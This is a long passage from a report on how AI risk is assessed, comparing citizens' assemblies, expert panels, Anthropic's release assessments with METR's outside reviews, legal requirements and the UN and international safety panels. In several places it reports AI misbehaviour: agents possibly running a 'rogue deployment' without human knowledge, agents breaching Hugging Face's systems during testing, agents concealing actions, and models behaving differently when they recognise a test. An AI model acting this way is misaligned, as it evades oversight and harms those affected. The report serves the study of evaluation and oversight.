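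A harder objection is that members depend on whoever briefs them. For example, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and one of the centre's own professors gave the introductory talk. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the 40 members viewed AI more favourably on average afterwards. They also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one possible recipient.

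That does not prove that the briefing swayed them. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and in a survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. Organisers can reduce the risk of swaying members by inviting speakers who disagree, publishing the material and letting outsiders evaluate the process, as Snohomish County planned to do.

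Random invitations don't remove bias either, because people can decline. In Switzerland, 7,000 people received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for all four days. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to be graduates and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers corrected for some of this when they drew the final 40, but they could not correct for the level of interest in AI among people who never replied.

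Organisers also control the agenda. In Snohomish County, some members wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept returning to what the county directly controlled. The members wrote their own proposals outside the sessions, and the organisers eventually added them to the report as an appendix.

The last objection is that governments can ignore the result, and Colombia's draft, which barely changed, supports it. The usual reply is that the body commissioning the consultation should promise in advance to answer each proposal, as the council in Snohomish County did. The body can still reject a proposal, but it has to give reasons that voters can judge.

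### Desirable but improbable

Many specialists in AI policy would like more citizen participation but don't expect to get it. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that maps disagreement instead of seeking consensus. They invited 203 European experts in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most thought new forms of participation in the EU, such as citizens' panels, were highly desirable but much less likely to happen. Five of the 22 first-round participants worked for the European Commission or Parliament, which would have a large part in setting up such panels.

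When experts were asked about gaps in the EU's approach to AI, 45% named the lack of ways for citizens to take part. Only the concentration of power in large US companies was named more often, at 55%. But when the experts ranked priorities, citizen participation came last, behind measures such as transparency and safety evaluations. The researchers suspect that doubts about feasibility explain the low ranking.

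Some of the experts also worried about tokenism. One wrote that participation matters, but that defining the decisions it would inform matters even more. Snohomish County had defined those decisions by asking for advice on its own use of AI, which its council has authority over, unlike what frontier AI companies build.

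## Risk assessment by AI companies and their outside evaluators

The company that builds a frontier model decides whether to release it and usually writes the risk assessment behind that decision. Most large developers have a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangers they look for, how they test for them and what safeguards they will add.

Companies follow similar steps. The developer describes a threat scenario, tests whether the model has the abilities the scenario requires, and compares the results with a threshold. It then chooses safeguards and writes a report, and a senior person or committee decides. Anthropic's release of 1 September 2026 is one example.

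### One release, from threat scenario to decision

Anthropic released one model in two versions on the same day. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 lifts some of those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which runs to about 210 pages, describes the tests and the company's conclusions. Besides cyberattacks, which it covers in a separate chapter, Anthropic considered four threats it regards as potentially catastrophic.

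| Threat | When the threshold applies | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background | Yes, as a precaution |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need | No |
| AI acting against its developer's intentions | People rely heavily on the model, and it has sensitive access and some ability to hide its actions | Yes, but the risk is low |
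| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI dramatically speeds up progress | No |

For the weapons thresholds, panels of specialists tried to plan attacks, mostly using an earlier version of the model without its usual refusals. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The chemists disagreed so much that choosing different ones could easily have changed the results.

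In another exercise, five biologists worked with experts in using language models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

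That is uncomfortably close to replacing scarce expertise. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their disadvantage in this scenario, but decided the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The model rarely had original ideas, it reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. These reasons are sensible, but they are judgements, and no score in the exercise would automatically have put the model over the threshold.

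The automated tests had clearer cut-offs. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It also scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.22. But Anthropic had already assumed that its models could help with known weapons, so these results did not change the decision. The company kept its existing safeguards, including security against model theft and classifiers that screen conversations in real time. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible.

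Tests mattered much less in Anthropic's decision on automated research. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of the company's older tests, so it did not run those tests. It relied most on its staff's experience working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior researchers. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, though it keeps many of the measurements behind that finding secret.

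The card appeared under the company's name. InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a machine-written summary of Anthropic's documents on the previous models, describes a procedure in which specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic was more open about individuals in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which named its four authors and two internal reviewers.

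A system card mainly explains what a new model changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the fuller argument about risk. It came out in August and covered the models that existed on 15 July. The report raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from AI acting against its developer's intentions from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### What outsiders can see and do

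Some specialists in fields where a model could pose a risk probe the model, as the chemists and biologists did for Mythos 5.1, and others help write the tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped develop the virology tasks. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, worked with Anthropic on two biological design tests, one of which compares the model with 57 human participants. These specialists influence what counts as evidence, but Anthropic decides what to conclude from it and publishes the results in its own report.

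Government institutes bring public money and, in some cases, security expertise that few charities have. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institute depends on companies' cooperation for early access and has no legal power to stop a release. The US government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 through a separate order, after their release.

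The best-documented independent evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley. It is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its two largest published projects on Anthropic in autumn 2026 had very different terms.

| | Test of Mythos 5.1 before release | Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 business days of model access | 11 weeks |
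| Access | The model and its visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, about 15 interviews |
| Payment | None | None, but free model use |
| Publication | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text | Anthropic could remove confidential information, and METR could disclose that it had |
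| Power to delay a release | None | None |

In the shorter exercise, METR (2026) found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with clear scores, but below expert level on work that needs judgement. It thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic cited this as consistent with its own conclusion, but METR had said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any of the company's thresholds.

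METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for the longer assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw far more but still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence the evaluators could and could not discuss, so readers know that the hidden evidence exists, although they cannot check it.

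METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, according to a METR notice reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

METR can also study several companies at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A test tied to one product launch would be unlikely to assess this risk, which exists before the company releases anything.

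Outside reviewers may also check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, without necessarily running tests of their own. For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) let METR read the passages it planned to withhold and asked whether withholding them was justified. In 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

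METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. The review therefore improved the argument, but METR published it in May, months after Anthropic had acted on the original assessment.

None of these arrangements gave METR the right to delay a model. After the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic agreed to an independent review by METR. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether Anthropic would postpone comparable training runs or deployments until the review was complete. That decision was up to Anthropic, just as OpenAI had made its own decision to pause its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards after an incident.

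### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest in requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

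A company can skip testing by outside evaluators before release in two cases. It can do so for a particular risk if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through an open call lasting 20 business days, and could not find any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

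The exemption for similar models could matter a great deal because companies now release updates every few months. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 broadly comparable to Mythos 5 in biology and in automating research. A company with such a finding could cite its own assessment to argue that it doesn't need an outside one. The exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on trivial updates, but a series of small updates could add up to a large change.

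California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved. A company can comply by reporting that it used none. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what would count as a violation is still unclear.

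Proposals for a US national law would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

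People also disagree about whether evaluators should need a licence. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress that would not require one. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Licensing could exclude evaluators with financial ties to a developer and make it harder for companies to choose the most lenient evaluator. But very few organisations can do this work, and a slow licensing system could leave companies with nobody to hire. An easier first step would be to require evaluators to publish their funding, access and editing terms, as METR largely does already.

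### How the companies' frameworks score

SaferAI, the non-profit that built the cyberattack models, has compared companies' safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

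Each criterion has a score from 0% to 100%, where 0% means the framework doesn't mention it. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the groups, and another gave them for governance. Two more researchers then reviewed everything, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

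Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from lacking commitments that another developer has already made.

The gap between the median score and the combined best practice was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for challenging decisions about risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role. The median score for this role was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Frameworks often did not make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it.

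Companies could earn credit on some criteria by having outsiders do the work. But Stelling and colleagues assessed only whether a commitment existed. A company could score well for promising an outside audit, then appoint an auditor without the necessary skill or independence, or break its promise. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without reporting the test results it had committed to share.

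The ranking also depends on what the assessor counts. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's written commitments were more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest, having helped write the framework of G42, which came third. One of its researchers was the lead author of the proposal it took its criteria from. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored, so the results are partly out of date.

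A company's safety framework might not prepare anyone outside the company for a failure, even if the framework gets a perfect score. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations would coordinate their response if prevention failed. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file what they would do in specified scenarios. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. The registry would involve people who might have to contain a dangerous model but have no part in deciding whether to release it.

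### Can a company judge its own model?

The main objection to company assessments is that the assessor gains from a favourable answer. A high estimate of risk can delay a product, require expensive safeguards or cause the company to lose customers to a competitor. Defenders reply that only developers have the access and knowledge to assess the risks properly.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test of both arguments, because METR reviewed much of the same evidence. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely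 too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nine weeks after Fable 5.1 became available.

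METR's separate estimate for October shows why the question is hard to settle. METR found that one broad index of Anthropic's model capabilities was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the additional speed, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. At the interval's upper end of 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.4.

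The threshold of two therefore lies within the uncertainty, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic can reasonably decide that its models have not crossed the line if it must act only on clear evidence of a doubling, but not if it must show that they are below the line. It took the more permissive approach, which required no knowledge that METR lacked. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows these documents closely, disputes the company's similar decision for its next model, though he thinks most of its threshold decisions turn out well.

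Anthropic also controls the wording of the thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In the August report, Anthropic accepted that its models might provide significant help but concluded that they did not meet the new definition. The new wording may describe the danger better, but when a company rewrites a limit that its models may have reached, someone else needs to judge whether the change was justified.

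Some of the evidence supports the company and shows that commercial pressure doesn't always determine its decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make its model Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It instead offered the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic also disclosed the lapse in The Next Web's headline, which gave outsiders information that nobody could have discovered by testing the public product.

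Privileged access also matters for detecting when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's analysis of its models' inner workings. In one set of behavioural tests, 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%. An evaluator who can only exchange messages with a model could not make this measurement. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour. An outside reviewer could press the company on this.

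There is therefore a much stronger case for relying on developers to collect evidence than to interpret it. METR could not have assessed Anthropic's research from the public report, yet a small team with access reached its own view within three months. Outsiders could do more of the interpretation if companies gave them access earlier.

An evaluator that has access only by invitation might soften its criticism to be invited back. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it criticised Anthropic's February report in May and began its 11-week assessment at the company in August. But METR had acknowledged after the 2025 sabotage review that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. An evaluator with a legal right to documents and interviews would depend less on the developer's goodwill.

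Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company, can request an external review of the risk reports. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report. METR did review the section on automated research, but under an agreement with the company.

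## How the choice of participants shapes the result

Anthropic picked the specialists who tested its model. Governments have a say in who joins the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel, both of which review the evidence on AI risk. Governments argued over who should sit on the UN panel, and the United States voted against the panel's membership.

### The International AI Safety Report

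The UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. Each participating government nominates one member of an advisory panel. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) listed nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Some were professors, others worked in ministries, and Japan's came from Sony. The US nominee worked at the Department of Commerce. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated someone, but the United States did not.

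The advisers give technical feedback but have no veto. A team of 33 wrote the 2026 edition, and the chair is ultimately responsible for the text. The advisory panel is geographically broad, but nearly all the writers who named an employer work in North America or Europe, with one exception at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. None works for a frontier developer, although Bengio and colleagues had companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI review a draft. Readers can see each contributor's employer, which reveals some conflicts of interest but not shareholdings or consulting work.

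The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024) summarises the procedures, which require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree. If differences remain, the report can note a dissenting view. Ireland's representative dissented in the interim report of May 2024, objecting that its tone was too negative. The first full edition came out in January 2025, followed by a shorter update in October 2025 and the second edition in February 2026.

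### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't specify whether these disclosures are public or what kind of interest would disqualify someone.

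Anyone could apply to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and according to its *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed the applications. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list in February 2026. An earlier draft of the resolution, described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, would have had a committee of 20, half of them nominated by member states, choose the members.

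The members are 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. Eight come from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. China, Germany and the United States have two each. But a member's nationality doesn't always match where they work. The member listed under Iran, for example, was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when she helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

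The General Assembly appointed the panel by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, complaining that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British representative asked the members to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them.

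The panel's first report came out in July 2026, four months after the panel first met. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Some members may therefore disagree with parts of it, but readers can't tell who or about what. In September the panel published a brief on loss of control, and in November it published another on countries' AI capacity. According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

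### Technical depth and political standing

A report carries more political weight if governments helped write it, but their involvement takes time and can weaken the findings. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line. A full cycle takes five to seven years, far too long for frontier AI.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) concluded that no single body could be fast, technically deep and acceptable to everyone. It recommended that the UN produce a broad report with heavy government involvement, and that independent scientists outside the UN write a yearly report on advanced AI. It warned that a scientist-led UN panel might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

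The UN chose a design close to the one they warned against. Its panel is led by scientists, publishes every year, and doesn't need governments to approve its findings. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted more say over the experts and the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel.

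So far the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not avoided difficult material about risk. Its September brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. A body that needed line-by-line approval could hardly have published this within months. The warning about legitimacy looks better founded, since the United States, where most frontier developers are based, has rejected the panel.

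The panel's broad membership also shows in its choice of topics. Its July report describes software that translated a Tigrinya sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. A group of virologists and frontier AI researchers would probably not have included that. But Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the panel did not explain how it selected and ranked its topics. Readers therefore can't tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters or because of who was on the panel.

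Governments limited what the panel could cover before choosing any members. The resolution excludes military AI, so the panel cannot address autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

The UN panel and the group behind the International AI Safety Report are less independent of each other than they seem. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the report, and at least three other panel members advised on the report's 2026 edition, which the UN report also cites. Their agreement on a conclusion is therefore weaker evidence for it than agreement between two separate groups would be.

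### Weighting experts by test results

An expert's nationality and reputation do not show whether their estimates are accurate. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

1. Organisers write about ten questions to which they know the answers and the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
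3. Organisers score the expert's calibration. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the low value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the high value. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit this pattern at least as badly by chance.
4. They also score how informative the answers are. Narrow ranges score higher.
5. They multiply the two scores and weight experts in proportion to the result. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

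Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions by giving a range for each value. Expert B gives narrower ranges than expert A, but more of the true values fall outside B's ranges.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the low value | 1 | 2 |
| Between low and middle | 4 | 3 |
| Between middle and high | 4 | 3 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
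| Information score (invented) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

The calibration score is calculated from the statistic 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values in each interval and *p* is the expected share. The statistic is 0.89 for A and 6.2 for B. On a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, these values correspond to calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.10.

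The organisers then ask what share of novices could complete a laboratory procedure with AI help. A's average estimate is 10% and B's is 40%. Equal weights give 25%, while Cooke's weights give 16% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%).

The weights can be unstable, though. If the true value for one of the ten test questions had fallen just inside B's range instead of just above it, B's calibration score would have been 0.31 and B's weight 43%. The combined answer would have been 23%, almost the same as with equal weights.

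In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined answers on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was somewhat worse, so people who mainly want to avoid overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights. In an earlier check of 14 studies, Clemen (2008) found that performance weights did better in only nine. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

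Good test questions are particularly hard to write for AI risk because they should resemble the real question, and there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. Lorenz and Fritz point out that even an observed attack would not reveal the underlying chance of success, because one outcome is compatible with many success rates. Organisers can ask about benchmark scores instead, but many experts already know the published ones, and predicting a score is a different skill from judging whether an attack would succeed. Unpublished results, such as those of a trial that measures how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, are more promising, but organisers would have to question the experts before the results came out.

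Giving more weight to forecasters who are accurate on short-run questions might not change the estimate, even if the questions are good. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so this weighting would have barely changed the average.

### Why AI experts disagree

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. The groups differed over how important AI safety is, although 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

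Field also asked experts whether they knew certain ideas from safety research. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that explaining them better would help.

Reading about AI safety might make people more worried, but the correlation between the two could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried and unworried forecasters suggests that reading alone would not close the gap between them, since both groups had barely changed their views after at least 50 hours on the subject.

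### Who ends up studying the danger

People tend to study a danger because they already think it is large, which can make a panel of specialists more pessimistic than the field they come from. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and 800 put it at 1%. If half of the worried researchers and one in 20 of the others go into risk research, there are 140 specialists, 100 of them worried. Even if nobody changes their estimate, the median is 10% among the specialists, compared with 1% in the whole field.

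The specialists may still be right. Some people become worried because they have studied the evidence, and an organiser who discounted their views would lose that knowledge. To separate this effect from the tendency of already worried people to enter the field, someone would have to record what researchers believe before they enter it and again some years later.

A broader survey gives some reason to doubt that selection fully explains the experts' concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, whatever their views on risk. The 2,778 respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an outcome as bad as human extinction, including permanent disempowerment. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, gave 3% for extinction by 2100. The questions differ, but the wider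 group does not seem much less worried. However, only about 15% of those invited replied, so worried researchers may have been overrepresented here too.

Working in the industry, by contrast, tends to lower participants' risk estimates. Staff may own shares in their employer, and people who think a company is endangering the world are less likely to join it or stay. Yet some join because they are worried and hope to make the technology safer, so an organiser can't assume that every employee will give a low estimate.

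Leaving companies out also limits the evidence an assessment can use. The 2024 interim report from Bengio's team relied on published work and, as Pouget and colleagues note, could not use proprietary data. By contrast, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company. Oweke doubts that this fits with governments' wish to protect the panel from industry influence.

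### The cases side by side

| Case | Who chose the participants | Criteria | Number | What they were asked | How answers were combined | What was published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting record, or publications and work history | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Probability of catastrophe and extinction | Median | Forecasts, arguments, later scores |
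| LEAP | Forecasting Research Institute | Prominence, or forecasting record | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | Probabilities and quantities, in regular surveys | Mostly median | Results of each survey |
| MIT Delphi study | MIT and University of Queensland | Two years in a relevant role or three contributions | 272 | Severity of 24 risks | Mean | Ranking and probabilities |
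| Ransomware model | SaferAI | Cybersecurity record or similar studies | 9 | AI's effect on each part of an attack | Simulation | Model and estimated damage |
| UK risk register | Government | Responsibility for the subject | An owner for each of 87 risks, plus reviewers | Likelihood and impact of a worst case | Scores on a matrix | Public version of a classified assessment |
| UK AI scenarios, 2026 | Government Office for Science | Policy role or expertise | 13 government bodies, 16 named outside experts | What could shape AI by 2030 | Team's judgement | Five scenarios |
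| Finnish foresight | Ministries and partner organisations | Office, expertise or membership of a group | 12 ministries, 283 workshop participants, about 300 citizens | Possible paths to 2045 | Removal of incompatible paths | Four scenarios, parliament's response |
| Snohomish County | Lottery among volunteers | Match to the population | 29 | How the county should use AI | 80% vote | 35 recommendations |
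| Mythos 5.1 assessment | Anthropic | Specialist knowledge | Staff and small panels | Whether the model crosses thresholds | Company's judgement | System card |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Governments, for the advisers | Expertise | 33 writers, 32 advisory nominees | What research shows about risks | Writers' judgement, under the chair | Annual report |
| UN panel | Secretary-General and General Assembly | Expertise, region, gender | 40 | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Broad consensus | Report and two briefs |

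None of the eleven gave participants more or less weight based on their answers to test questions. In most cases the organisers chose the participants and also wrote the question, so they influenced the answer in two ways. Most results also depended on who agreed to take part, even in Snohomish County, which used a lottery to select people.

Participants differ most in what they can put on the record. A forecaster who disagrees with the rest of a panel still contributes a number, which readers can see in the spread of answers. When an official disagrees with a risk score, or a member of the UN panel disagrees with colleagues, there may be no public record of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested letting a political council add dissenting footnotes to the panel's annual report. That would be an easy improvement, and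 the panel's scientists should have the same right.

The cases also differ in whose circumstances they describe. The two international bodies review global evidence, but a power cut or a mistranslation can be much more dangerous in one country than another. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes an alternative that the UN already uses for epidemics, in which each country assesses itself and the UN compiles the results. Local officials know their own hospitals and laws, but the quality of their assessments would vary.

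### Choosing people for one question

Suppose the UK government wants to fill the gap in its risk register. It asks how likely it is that, during 2027 or 2028, an AI agent that its operators cannot stop will cut off electricity, water or hospital care for at least 10,000 people in Britain for more than 24 hours. Twelve people could make the estimate:

- Four engineers, from an electricity network, a water company, a hospital trust and a cloud provider, because they know which systems staff can run by hand and how fast they can disconnect the rest.
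- Two specialists in responding to cyberattacks, because they have removed intruders from real networks and know how long it takes.
- Three researchers who study how AI agents evade control, because the engineers may never have seen one do so. At least one should think a loss of control unlikely, and none should work for a developer.
- Three superforecasters, because they have a forecasting record and no career in the subject to protect.

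Other people should contribute without estimating. Staff from two rival developers would describe incidents and unreleased agents, answer questions, and leave before the estimating starts, because their employers gain from a low figure. An official from the science department would help write the scenario, because the department may have to act on it, but would not estimate, because the department's budget could depend on the score. Once the estimate exists, residents drawn by lottery could discuss how much of this risk is acceptable. They should include people who rely on medical equipment at home, who would be among the first in danger during a power cut.

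The mix of participants affects the result even if everyone is honest and well informed. Suppose the six engineers and response specialists all answer 0.2%, the superforecasters 0.5% and the AI researchers 5%. The median of the twelve answers is 0.35%. If the panel instead had six AI researchers and only three engineers and response specialists, and each group gave the same answers, the median would be 2.75%, about eight times as high. The government should therefore publish each group's median next to the overall one.

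## Keeping an assessment current as capabilities change

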